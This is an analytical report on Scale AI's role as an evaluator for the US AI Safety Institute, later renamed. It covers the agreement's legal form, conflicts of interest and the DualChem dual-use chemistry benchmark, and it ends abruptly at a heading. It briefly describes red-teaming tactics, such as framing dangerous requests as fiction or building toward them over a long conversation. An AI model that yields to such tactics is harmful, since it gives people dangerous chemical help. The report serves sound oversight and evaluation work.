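# Scale AI as an Authorized Evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute

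## The institute, the company and the terms used for private testing

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute, the US government's testing body for AI models, chose it as the "first third-party evaluator authorized to assess AI models on its behalf" (FedScoop, *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*). Four months later Meta, which builds models that such tests would cover, bought 49% of the company. Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale and ran it at the time of the agreement, is now Meta's chief AI officer, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The agreement's first benchmark, a set of chemistry questions, came out on 28 October 2026 in a post on Scale's blog, *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026).

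### A testing body that cannot compel a test

The institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden issued in 2023. The order did not mention it directly, as Christina Knight recalled in Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), a podcast interview. Knight had been a senior policy adviser at the institute and by then led safety and evaluations work at Scale. Britain set up the first such body. Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, announced the American one in early November 2023, and it opened the following February. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years.

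The institute has no power to order developers to submit models, so it sees unreleased models only when their makers agree to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree. In August 2024, each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. That November, the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

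This weakness is normal for such bodies. Knight counted ten safety institutes or similar government offices around the world in 2025, of which only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator. South Korea's institute was about to take on evaluating models under a new law, but others would enforce the law.

The American institute has since become more central to policy but has gained no visible power to compel developers. By October 2026 it had a role in the administration's framework for testing the most advanced models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Yet its mission, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still rests on voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards for industry. The institute therefore could not give Scale the power to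 enforce its tests, and a developer that ignored them would break no rule.

The institute's position also looks weak because it seems to exist by executive decision. Two legislative proposals from 2026 would change that. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the secretary of commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of enactment. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on the center, under the name it took in June 2025. Commerce secretaries have remade the institute freely, which would be harder if Congress had written it into law.

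### Three names in sixteen months

The institute appears under three names in the public documents on Scale's agreement. In early June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff at the time.

The institute's stated purpose changed along with its name. In 2024 NIST said the institute's task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. From June 2025 it was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes its president, Brad Carson, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

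On testing, Carson had a point. Knight told Frazier and colleagues that the early institute already focused on national security and public safety: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of models to develop other models in harmful ways. NIST's current examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They no longer include AI systems that help build AI systems, though the wording does not exclude them. The larger additions to the institute's work are assessing foreign rivals' models for hidden malicious behavior and guarding American companies against what NIST calls burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

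The institute's 2025 mission included making voluntary agreements with private "developers and evaluators", according to a report on the Commerce Department's announcement by SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy. The institute's stated work therefore included private testers such as Scale after its name changed, four months after Scale had signed.

The institute was renamed for the second time in the autumn of 2026, very probably between 29 September and 12 October. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it the same day. By the next day NIST had changed its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which still carries the date it was first put up. On 12 October Reuters was already using the institute's new name,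 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Judging by the dates and the wording, the order probably caused the renaming.

The new terms do not widen the institute's scope. Giella reports that the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so an "SI system" in a government document from late 2026 can be simple software. Later documents also use the institute's new name when describing earlier events. Sehwag writes that Scale signed its agreement with CAISSI in February 2025, although the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute then.

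The change in who directs the institute may matter more than either of its name changes. In spring 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters, citing The Information. By 8 November, the institute's staff were reporting to the White House, and the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

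The halt in publishing was partial or temporary. NIST lists a draft guide from the institute on how to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Still, a government body that vouches for a private tester lends it some of its own credibility, and the institute's credibility now depends partly on how independently of the White House its staff can work.

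### What Scale AI sold, and what it had tested

Scale's main business before 2025 was organizing people to produce training data for machine learning and selling the results. Models learn from examples, many of which are useless until a person labels them. The work included outlining the pedestrian in a street photograph, or writing a good answer to a medical question for a model to imitate. FedScoop describes Scale as a company that primarily provides training data and also helps other companies manage their models.

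The same trade later began to supply human feedback. Workers read two answers from a model to the same question and pick the better one. A developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well on that prediction. Whoever supplies the choices therefore helps to shape how the finished model behaves. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes models both safer and more capable, as Knight pointed out. One of its inventors, Paul Christiano, was among the institute's first senior staff.

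Scale also had a research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which had worked on methods for testing models since 2023. In announcing the agreement, Scale listed the lab's credentials, including WMDP and BrowserART. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests whether a model has knowledge of biology and computer security that could be used for research or an attack. It doesn't measure whether anyone could do harm with that knowledge. BrowserART stress-tests AI systems that browse the web. The lab had also studied how models respond when people probe them over several turns of conversation instead of with a single question.

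The lab's best-known test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that Scale made with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The lab built it because models were scoring too high on older tests for the scores to distinguish them. In mid-2025, Knight said, most leading models still did worse on it than on other tests.

This is good evidence that Scale's researchers could write demanding tests, but it does not show how the company would treat a customer whose model did badly, because publishing a benchmark is a different job from inspecting a client and reporting the results. The list also comes from Scale's own announcement, which was meant to attract developers to its new service.

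Scale had worked for the government as a tester once before. In 2024 the Department of Defense gave it a one-year contract to devise a way of testing the department's large language models, which are AI systems that produce text. The department was going to use the models, so it had good reason to want to learn of any problems early. The agreement with the institute was different because the developers themselves would come to Scale, and they may have mixed feelings about having problems found.

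### The terms

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Knight separates capability evaluations, such as sets of mathematics or coding problems, from safety evaluations, which measure how well a model resists misuse. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed questions and scoring, which makes it possible to compare models. Red teaming is less structured, with testers acting as attackers and looking for a way past the model's safeguards, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction or by working toward it slowly over a long conversation.

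Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. Once the questions and answers leak, they may end up in developers' training data, and a model can then answer every question correctly but fail a new test of the same skill. One remedy is to keep the questions secret, which makes the benchmark a held-out test. However, outsiders then cannot check the questions and have to trust whoever keeps them.

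A *third-party evaluator* is a tester that is neither the developer of the model (the first party) nor its buyer or user (the second). In its announcement, Scale AI wrote that "independent entities" would do the technical testing, but a tester can meet the definition of a third party and still earn much of its income from the developer.

*Authorization* means choosing a firm for a task, while *accreditation* means checking that a firm meets published requirements. If a town asks a local garage to check the brakes on its school buses, it has authorized the garage, whether or not it explains its choice. A state accredits inspection stations if it publishes a list of the equipment and training they need, visits them to check, confirms that they have no stake in the results, and revokes the license of any station that keeps passing buses with bad brakes.

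The town's garage may well be better than the licensed station, but a parent who wonders whether to trust it has only the town's judgment to go on. With the licensed station, the parent can read the criteria and has somewhere to complain.

An authorization is a government body's statement that a named private party may do a task for it or with it. An accreditation is a formal finding that a tester is competent and impartial, which is made against published criteria and can be withdrawn. NIST is familiar with the difference because it runs an accreditation program for laboratories. When Scale announced its agreement with the institute, it named no criteria it had been required to meet and no way it could lose the role. On those facts, the institute had authorized Scale but not accredited it.

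A *conflict of interest* is a tie that gives a tester a reason to favor or harm the party it tests, whether or not the tester acts on it. If the garage also sells repairs, it has a reason to fail buses, because each failure brings it paid work. It also has a reason to pass a bus if it fitted the brakes last month, since a failure would expose its own poor work. Scale was in a comparable position on the day of the announcement, because it wanted to test models for an industry that was already buying its training data.

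## Establishing what the agreement authorized

The importance of Scale's ties to AI developers depends on what the institute allowed the company to do. The agreement does not appear to be public, so the available evidence is what Scale and reporters wrote about it, what its legal form permits, and how the partners planned to split the work. Based on this evidence, the institute most likely agreed to do research with Scale, and Scale could offer the resulting tests to developers. Nothing public shows that the institute authorized Scale to act in its name.

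### The wording of the announcement

The words "authorized" and "on its behalf" come from a FedScoop article by Madison Alder. Alder worked from a release that Scale had shared before the announcement on 10 February 2025, and quoted only Summer Yue, Scale's director of research.

In its own post, Scale AI more modestly describes a partnership to develop better ways of testing advanced models. The institute and SEAL would write new evaluations together, and developers could then choose to have Scale run those evaluations on their models. The post does not contain the word "authorized". Perhaps the release did, or Alder chose the word as a fair summary.

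People who act on someone's behalf normally report to that person. If a landlord sends a surveyor to inspect an apartment, the landlord gets the report, whether or not the tenant likes it. Under the arrangement described in Scale's post, the developer gets the report and decides whether the institute sees it. Scale would be more like a surveyor who is called in by the tenant and uses a checklist the landlord helped write.

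On its blog's index page, *Company Updates & Technology Articles*, Scale went further than its post. An entry for the same day advertises "AISI-approved" evaluations. Approval would mean that the institute had reviewed particular tests and found them good enough. On 10 February the partners had not yet written the new tests, so the institute could only have approved some of SEAL's older work, and Scale did not claim that it had. The entry also calls the assessments "third-party validated". That could mean that Scale, as the third party, checks the developer's model, or that someone independent has checked Scale's tests. Only the first meaning fits what Scale announced.

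NIST seems not to have published a statement at the time that would settle what the agreement authorized. The institute's news list, as of early December 2026, has no item on Scale, although it has one on a similar agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. This is weak evidence, since the list also leaves out agreements that NIST announced in May 2026. Still, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the institute in 2024, NIST published its own description of the terms. The public descriptions of Scale's agreement come from the company or from reporters who relied on it.

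Scale has publicly named the institute as its partner since February 2025, and NIST could easily have denied it, so the agreement very likely exists. But a company has an incentive to describe its own government agreement in the most flattering terms, and nobody can check Scale's wording against the government's.

### What the legal form permits

Neither Scale's post nor Alder's first report gave the agreement's legal form. The form was public by October 2026, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) identified it as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to help companies work with federal laboratories and turn the results into products.

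The rules are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Each side may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. Only the partner may contribute money, which the laboratory may use to hire people for the project beyond the agency's usual staffing limits.

If the February 2025 agreement is an ordinary CRADA, the institute paid Scale nothing under it. In that case the institute was also not buying a testing service, because the law keeps procurement contracts separate from CRADAs, so Scale did not have to beat other bidders on price or quality. Whether Scale paid the institute anything is unknown. Such a payment would be legal, but readers would want to know about it because the institute would be taking money from a tester that benefits from the institute's reputation.

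A CRADA is also easy to get. NIST tells prospective partners that "virtually any organization" may enter into one. According to an Air Force guide, the laboratory picks the partner but must try to give others an equal opportunity, and the process takes less time and effort than ordinary procurement. Section 3710a requires the laboratory's director to give special consideration to small businesses and preference to firms located in the United States that will make any resulting products mostly there. The head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject or change an agreement, and NIST must approve each of its CRADAs before the work starts (NIST, 2009). None of these rules requires anyone to check whether the partner is competent or impartial.

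Section 3710a addresses only government employees' conflicts of interest. It requires each agency to ensure that its standards of conduct cover cases such as a former employee negotiating an agreement with the agency. Congress set no such rule for the partner's own interests, which makes sense for most CRADAs. A company that helps a federal laboratory develop a better battery, for example, is supposed to have a stake in the battery. Because CRADAs suit partners who want to profit from the research, they are an odd choice for appointing a neutral evaluator.

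A CRADA can involve little selection, so signing one does not by itself make an organization an authorized evaluator. NIST's AI consortium is an example. NIST founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, to work on guidelines and standards, and brought in more than 280 organizations. Scale AI joined under an arrangement separate from the February 2025 agreement. In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium and invited any organization with relevant technical capabilities to apply, saying it would select from the complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. All new members must be screened, and nearly all sign a CRADA.

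The institute presumably thought harder about a two-party agreement with Scale than about one consortium member among hundreds. But section 3710a has no provision for a partner to act in the government's name, certify other companies' products or demand access to them. It doesn't make a partner exclusive either, so the institute could have signed the same agreement with Scale's rivals. The section leaves an agency's other powers intact, so Scale could have been more than a research partner, but that role would have to come from the agreement's particular terms or from another law. A CRADA is much better evidence that a firm was authorized to do a task with the government than that it was authorized to do the task on the government's behalf.

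### The terms NIST usually sets

NIST's standard form for a two-party agreement, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), puts the details of the work in an attached research plan and leaves room for exceptions to the standard terms. This is a blank form, not the text Scale signed. If the institute used something like it, the research plan would show what Scale may do.

NIST should be able to find that document, because section 3710a requires every agency to keep a record of its CRADAs, though not to publish them. A journalist or a competitor could request the plan under the Freedom of Information Act, but might receive it with parts blacked out.

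Under the law on CRADAs, the institute may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from Scale. It may also withhold information that the joint research produces, for up to five years, if it would have counted as confidential had it come from a company. (An agency can extend this to 30 years for technology that takes unusually long to reach the market, such as nuclear technology.) The power to withhold joint research helps keep a benchmark's questions secret, but the institute might also be able to use it to withhold a report on the benchmark's flaws. A report the partners wrote in October 2026 could stay secret until October 2031, when few people will still be using the models it covers.

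Under the usual intellectual property terms, each side owns what its staff invent. The partner gets the first option to license inventions that NIST's researchers made or helped to make. The government normally gets a free license to use the partner's inventions for its own purposes. NIST also requires partners to do their share of the research substantially in the United States, which would limit where Scale could have questions written.

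These terms were designed for inventions, and a list of chemistry questions is not much like an invention. They do not settle whether the institute holds all the questions and answers and may run the test without Scale, which is what matters most for a benchmark. Unless it can, the institute has to rely on Scale for every test, and it can't check Scale's results or keep testing if the two stop working together.

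NIST's current consortium terms are stricter about publicity than Scale's February 2025 wording would suggest. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement lets members speak publicly about the consortium only in a prescribed paragraph, which states that NIST "does not endorse any product or service used". Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST a draft of any opinion article for clearance before publishing it. NIST warns that it will act against members who go beyond the agreed text.

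A consortium member who advertised "AISI-approved" tests would clearly break these terms, but they date from 2026 and are not the terms of Scale's agreement. Scale may have had a looser publicity clause, or the institute may have cleared the post without seeing the entry on the index page. The consortium's rules do show that NIST does not regard signing a CRADA as an endorsement, so there is no reason to treat it as one unless NIST says otherwise about a particular partner.

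### Who does which part of the work

Whoever chooses a test's subject decides which dangers get attention, and the test's difficulty depends on who writes the questions. Scale has described how these two roles are divided on three occasions: in its announcement, in its May 2026 policy post *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation*, and when it published the first benchmark that October.

| Task | Plan of February 2025 | Scale's account of May 2026 | First benchmark, October 2026 |
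|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Not stated; mathematics, reasoning and coding were possible subjects | The government, in Scale's proposal for future tests | The government, which chose chemistry |
| Writing the questions | The institute and Scale together | Scale, with government expertise | Chemistry experts, within a scope that government experts helped to set |
| Running the tests | Scale | Scale | Scale |
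| Seeing the results | The developer and Scale; the institute only if the developer agrees | The government and the developer, in Scale's proposal | Everyone, since Scale published them |
| Interpreting the results | The developer, and the institute for standards and policy | The government | Scale published findings and left policy to the government |
| Paying | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

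Over time, Scale took on more of the work of writing the evaluations. The February 2025 post was inconsistent about who would write them. In one place, the partners were to develop them jointly, and in another, the government was to create benchmarks while independent entities did the testing. The second arrangement would have separated writing the tests from running them, but by May 2026 Scale was doing both, with the government as adviser. According to Sehwag, the government's experts informed the first benchmark's scope and its taxonomy, the scheme for sorting questions into types.

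Having Scale write the questions as well as run them is practical because writing hundreds of expert questions is slow and expensive, and organizing experts for such work is Scale's business. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy and government relations, told FedScoop that the company had the skill and capacity to build good evaluations, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. But an error or bias in Scale's approach could affect both the questions and the way Scale runs them. The institute would be more likely to notice such a problem if it wrote some questions itself or repeated some of the tests.

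In 2025 Scale suggested testing general abilities such as mathematics and coding, which developers like to advertise. According to Fenkell, it later asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Letting the government choose is better, because a tester that chose its own subjects could avoid those in which its customers' models do badly, and outsiders might not notice. The idea for the partnership itself, however, came out of Scale's contacts with the newly founded institute, by Fenkell's account. It does not sound as though the institute first decided what it needed and then looked for the best firm.

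Fenkell said that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. That limit on Scale's role is sensible but incomplete, because Scale also published its own conclusions, including that a model's refusals alone may not be enough to handle requests with both good and harmful uses. A company that reports the scores first can influence how people interpret them before others do.

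In its May 2026 post, Scale also argued for changing the system, complaining that developers control what gets tested, how, and what they disclose. Scale's own February 2025 plan had let developers keep their results from the institute. Now Scale wanted the government to name the risks it cared about and commission outside evaluators to test for them. Developers would give access to their models under formal agreements, and the findings would go to the government.

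That would be an improvement, because the government would learn of bad results too. But Scale was recommending a system in which companies like Scale would be, in its words, "the backbone". It also wrote that the system could start at once, without new legislation or agencies. This may be true of the testing, which developers could agree to voluntarily. But if the government commissions evaluations in the ordinary sense, it pays for them, and it would need a different kind of contract from the CRADA that Scale gave as its example of the system at work.

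### A small developer's route through the channel

Suppose a company with fifteen employees finishes a coding model in the spring of 2025. It has no agreement with the institute, which, as FedScoop noted, has so far tested only large companies' models. Under the plan, the company instead gives Scale access to the model, and Scale runs the jointly written coding tests and returns the scores. Scale compared the service to a college readiness test, saying it would show developers how their models perform in the real world and help them improve the models before release.

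The company then decides who else sees the scores. Sharing good scores with the institute carries little risk and may impress customers. If the scores are bad, for example because the model often wrote code with security holes, the company can fix the model and test it again, or release it as it is without telling anyone.

Letting developers choose whether to share their scores would distort what the institute learns. If ten small developers use the service, six do well and four do badly, and only the six share their scores, the institute sees six good results and cannot tell the other four from developers who never took the test. Scale wrote that the institute would use evaluation data to inform standards and policies, but data collected this way would make models look better than they are. The comparison with college tests also fails, because a college can turn away applicants who send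 no score.

Still, there is a decent case for letting developers choose whether to share their scores. Testing is voluntary, and many might decline it if a bad score went straight to the government. A developer who finds a fault in private and fixes it has still made the model safer. The tester could keep most of this benefit and give the institute more information by reporting how many models it had tested and the distribution of scores, without naming anyone. Scale's announcement did not include such reporting.

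The other attraction for a small developer was that it could test once and share the results with safety institutes around the world. This would save work only if those institutes accepted Scale's tests in place of their own. Scale mentioned a network of ten nations, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada, but wrote only that it looked forward to setting up similar programs with more of them. In February 2025, the developer could not count on any institute outside the United States to accept the results.

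It also could not know what the test would cost. The institute could not pay Scale under a CRADA, so the money had to come from the developer, Scale itself or a separate government contract. Scale argued that third-party testing would save governments the expense of building their own facilities, but someone still has to pay for those facilities. The developer seems the most likely payer, because Scale is a business and was offering developers a service. But Scale might have offered cheap or free tests to win customers for its training data. Either way, Scale would have had a reason to keep the developer happy.

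### How other agreements compare

By contrast, the institute's own 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their models, so its staff could test them and see every result, including bad scores. The developers still decided whether to sign. NIST also described joint research on reducing the risks found in testing.

In May 2026 the institute extended this approach to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

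Scale announced nothing comparable for its own channel. Its main advantage was that it could serve small developers with whom the institute had no agreement. Two weeks after NIST gave the figure of 40 evaluations, Scale wrote that Washington did not yet have a standing, independent capability to evaluate models, a claim that looks overstated given that figure. Scale could fairly reply that the institute needs developers' consent to see their unreleased models, but Scale needs that consent too.

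The agreement with OpenMined is the best test of what a CRADA implies, because it has the same legal form and NIST itself described it. OpenMined makes open-source software that lets organizations run computations together without handing over their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the agreement, under which CAISI and OpenMined are to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. A solution would also help testers like Scale, since a developer may not want to hand over an unreleased model and the tester may not want to reveal its questions.

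NIST described its work with OpenMined as a research project that would inform voluntary standards and best practices. It did not call OpenMined an authorized evaluator or say that anyone could go to it to have a model tested. So if Scale's role was larger, having a CRADA does not by itself explain why. The agreements may well differ in their research plans, but the contrast could also arise because NIST wrote the OpenMined announcement and Scale wrote its own.

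Scale's later agreements abroad suggest that it usually offers joint research. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. According to Scale AI (2025), the two would share data, build benchmarks, carry out red teaming, and work together on safety standards and policy, including how to implement South Korea's new AI law. Scale did not say it would test models on the Korean institute's behalf, and it did not offer developers a channel like the American one.

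The Korean memorandum gives Scale more influence in one respect than the American announcement did, because a company that helps a government decide how to apply a law may affect the obligations of its own customers and their competitors. Scale's experience could make the rules more practical, but the Korean government would need to know which developers buy from Scale before it could judge Scale's advice.

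Scale also has a memorandum with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents its first result, a test of legal reasoning under Singapore law. The benchmark has 1,860 scenarios from ten areas of law, and Scale and IMDA used it to evaluate 19 models. It came out two weeks after the American chemistry benchmark and looks like the same kind of project, in which a government body contributes to a test on a subject it cares about and Scale publishes how existing models did. Scale needed neither a CRADA nor the title of authorized evaluator to do this in Singapore.

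### Questions to ask of any such announcement

The same checks apply whenever a company announces that a government has chosen it to test AI models. Most require only one email to the company or the agency, and even a refusal to answer is informative.

- Has the government body published its own description, and which verb does it use? "Partner with", "select", "authorize", "approve" and "accredit" are very different claims, and companies have a reason to pick the strongest.
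- What is the legal form, and which attached document defines the work? A reader who can get only one page should ask for the research plan or the statement of work.
- Could a competitor get the same agreement by applying? If so, having one says little about the quality of the firm.
- What did the government check before it signed? Useful answers would include the firm's past tests, its security, its owners and its income from the developers it would test.
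- Who sees a bad result if the developer would rather hide it?
- Does the government have the full test, and may it run the test again without the firm's help?
- Who pays for each test, and what else does the payer buy from the tester?
- What does the firm have to deliver, and by when? Without a date, an agreement can go on producing good publicity long before it produces a test.
- What would end the arrangement? The answer should cover poor work, a new conflict of interest and a change of owner.

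## Checking what was delivered: one chemistry benchmark and the institute's own tests

In February 2025 Scale described a testing service for AI developers. By early December 2026 it had published one benchmark under the agreement, DualChem, with scores for more than 30 models. The public record contains no other tests that Scale ran for the institute, and no sign that any developer submitted a model to Scale through the service.

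### The promises and the public record

| Scale's description, February 2025 | Public record, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests written jointly with the institute | One benchmark, with government experts advising on its scope |
| Subjects that "may include" mathematics, reasoning and coding | Chemistry |
| Testing open to developers of all sizes | No known users |
| Testing before release | Scores for more than 30 models, with no mention of unreleased ones |
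| One test, with results shared among safety institutes | No report of shared results |

The change of subject to chemistry matters least, because Scale AI had named mathematics, reasoning and coding only as possibilities, and chemistry is closer to the institute's national security work. The missing users matter more, because the channel was supposed to reach developers of all sizes, an aim FedScoop put at the top of its first report.

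Scale publicized the agreement before the first test existed, so it would probably have publicized its first users too, or at least their number, if it had any. Some developers may still have used the channel privately. When FedScoop asked in October 2026 about other work with the institute, Fenkell said that Scale could not share details but was having great discussions.

The timing also makes secret use of Scale's channel unlikely. The channel was to rely on "methods jointly developed under this agreement", and Sehwag calls DualChem the first benchmark to result from the agreement. Unless the partners had finished other tests and kept them secret, developers had no test to take until late October 2026. The small company imagined earlier, which finished a coding model in the spring of 2025, would have waited about a year and a half for a test that covers chemistry rather than coding.

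Scale also did not need the channel to produce DualChem's scores, because anyone with an account can send questions to a released model, whether or not its developer has agreed to a test. The agreement added the government's advice on what to ask. That advice is valuable, but pre-deployment testing is a different service, in which a developer shares a model before its public release, while there is still time to fix it.

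Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. The first benchmark took more than 20 months from the announcement. Some of that delay may not have been Scale's fault, since the institute changed its name, mission and leadership in that time. A second benchmark should go faster, but a government that wanted tests in five fields would still be wise to ask Scale for delivery dates.

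### How DualChem works

Knowledge is *dual-use* if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Many safety benchmarks consist of plainly harmful requests and measure how often a model refuses them. DualChem covers the harder cases, in which a graduate student troubleshooting an experiment and a person planning harm might ask the same question. Sehwag told FedScoop that the dual-use element often lies in the laboratory process, which can make either a good material or a bad one.

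Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them before Scale included them. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. Scale avoided artificial or openly hostile prompts because they may not resemble what chemists ask.

Scale measured how accurately the models answered, whether they recognized a question as dual-use, and whether they answered it anyway. It also had the models rate how serious a scenario's risk was and compared their ratings with experts' judgments. In a separate part of the study, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry attempted dual-use tasks with and without a model's help.

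Scale keeps the questions secret, which Fenkell considers essential to trusting the results, but each use makes that harder. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, Scale has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy unless a contract forbids it. Scale may well have such contracts, and anyone who relies on the benchmark for several years should ask about them.

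### Accuracy and refusals

The models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. The higher figure is more useful for judging danger, because someone looking for help would choose the best model they could get.

A high score is ambiguous, though, because it means both that a model is a good chemistry assistant, which its developer would like to advertise, and that it could help someone do harm. Accuracy may also reflect caution as well as skill, depending on how Scale counts refusals, which Sehwag does not explain. Suppose a model could answer 67% of the questions correctly but refuses one in five, regardless of difficulty. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores about 54%, the same as a less capable model that never refuses. An official who saw only the two scores might conclude that the models posed the same risk.

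It also matters whether the questions were multiple choice. If each had four options, guessing would score about 25%, and the chemistry graduates' unaided score of about 32% would be only slightly better. Sehwag's references to "substantive answers" suggest that the models wrote out their replies. If so, guessing would have helped little, but someone had to grade the replies. Graders can disagree about partly correct answers, so a full account of the benchmark needs to include the grading rules.

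DualChem probably tests the public versions of models. Sehwag does not mention access to versions with reduced safeguards, which the institute often gets. Testing the public version is the right way to judge whether safeguards work, but it may understate what a model could do for someone who gets around them.

### How much the models helped people

With a model's help, the graduates answered about 48% of questions correctly, up from about 32%. This is the most important result for policy because governments worry more about what people can do with a model than about what it knows.

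Sehwag's post does not describe what help people had without the model, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the model. If they worked from memory, a search engine or a textbook might have produced some of the same gain. Scale had used a clearer design in an earlier study with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people who had models with people who had only the internet, which isolates what a model adds to freely available help.

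The post also does not give the number of participants, which affects how precisely the gain can be estimated. Suppose Scale compared two separate groups, and individual scores in each typically differed from the group's average by 15 points. With 20 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from 7 to 25 points. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 4 points and the range 12 to 20. The smaller study would still show that models help, but its estimate of how much would be imprecise.

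Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to learn how much uplift a novice could get. People with a chemistry degree are novices only compared with specialists. They can phrase a question properly and notice when an answer makes no sense, so someone without that training might gain less. But someone who starts with less knowledge also has more to gain, and the result for graduates does not show which effect is larger.

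The assisted graduates also did slightly worse than the average model working alone, and much worse than the best one. If they worked on the same questions with one of the best models, they would have done better by copying its answers. Perhaps they used a weaker model, asked it the wrong things or rejected good answers. Measuring uplift at a single moment can therefore miss what people will achieve once they learn to use the tools.

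These results only cover answering questions. Carrying out a procedure also takes equipment, materials, practice and the ability to recover from mistakes. DualChem tests none of these, so a 16-point rise in correct answers does not mean a 16-point rise in anyone's chance of making something dangerous.

In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the institute announced its draft guide to measuring uplift four weeks after DualChem came out. Scale may have known the guide was coming, but it had no public standard to follow at the time. It could still report the study again in the form the guide's final version recommends.

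### Recognizing a risk and answering anyway

Scale's most striking finding is that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then gave a substantive answer in most cases. Recognizing a risk and refusing to answer were only weakly connected. To see what that means, imagine a model that labels 300 of the 600 questions as risky. If it refuses 20% of those and 15% of the rest, the label makes almost no difference to what it does. (These figures are invented, since Sehwag's summary gives no refusal rates.)

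This was also what surprised Sehwag most. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more in the opposite case. Sehwag told FedScoop that they "don't see this dependency".

DualChem's finding, if it holds up, suggests that when a request is ambiguous, developers can't safely assume that a model able to recognize danger will act on it. Sehwag reasonably concludes that refusals alone may not be enough of a safeguard. Developers could add other checks, such as verifying who is asking before the model gives detailed help.

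But the test's design probably weakens the connection, because Scale left out explicit requests for harm, which models are most likely both to recognize and to refuse. Height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who scores most among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a model's judgment of risk could matter a lot across all chemistry questions but very little among 600 that experts chose for being ambiguous.

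Answering a risky question is also not always a mistake. Chemists ask these questions in their work, and a model that refused them all would be of little use in a laboratory. Sehwag acknowledges that safeguards have to be balanced against beneficial uses. To call the answers failures, Scale would need to establish which questions a careful expert would have declined and report how often the models answered those.

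Scale asked experts to label some scenarios as benign or harmful. The models' severity scores agreed only weakly with the experts' judgments and varied considerably from case to case. Sehwag infers that models notice when a subject is sensitive but can't reason about what makes a question dual-use. That inference depends partly on how well the experts agreed with one another. If two chemists often disagree about the same scenario, a model cannot agree closely with both, and its poor score partly reflects how hard the judgment is.

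### Which models, and which ties

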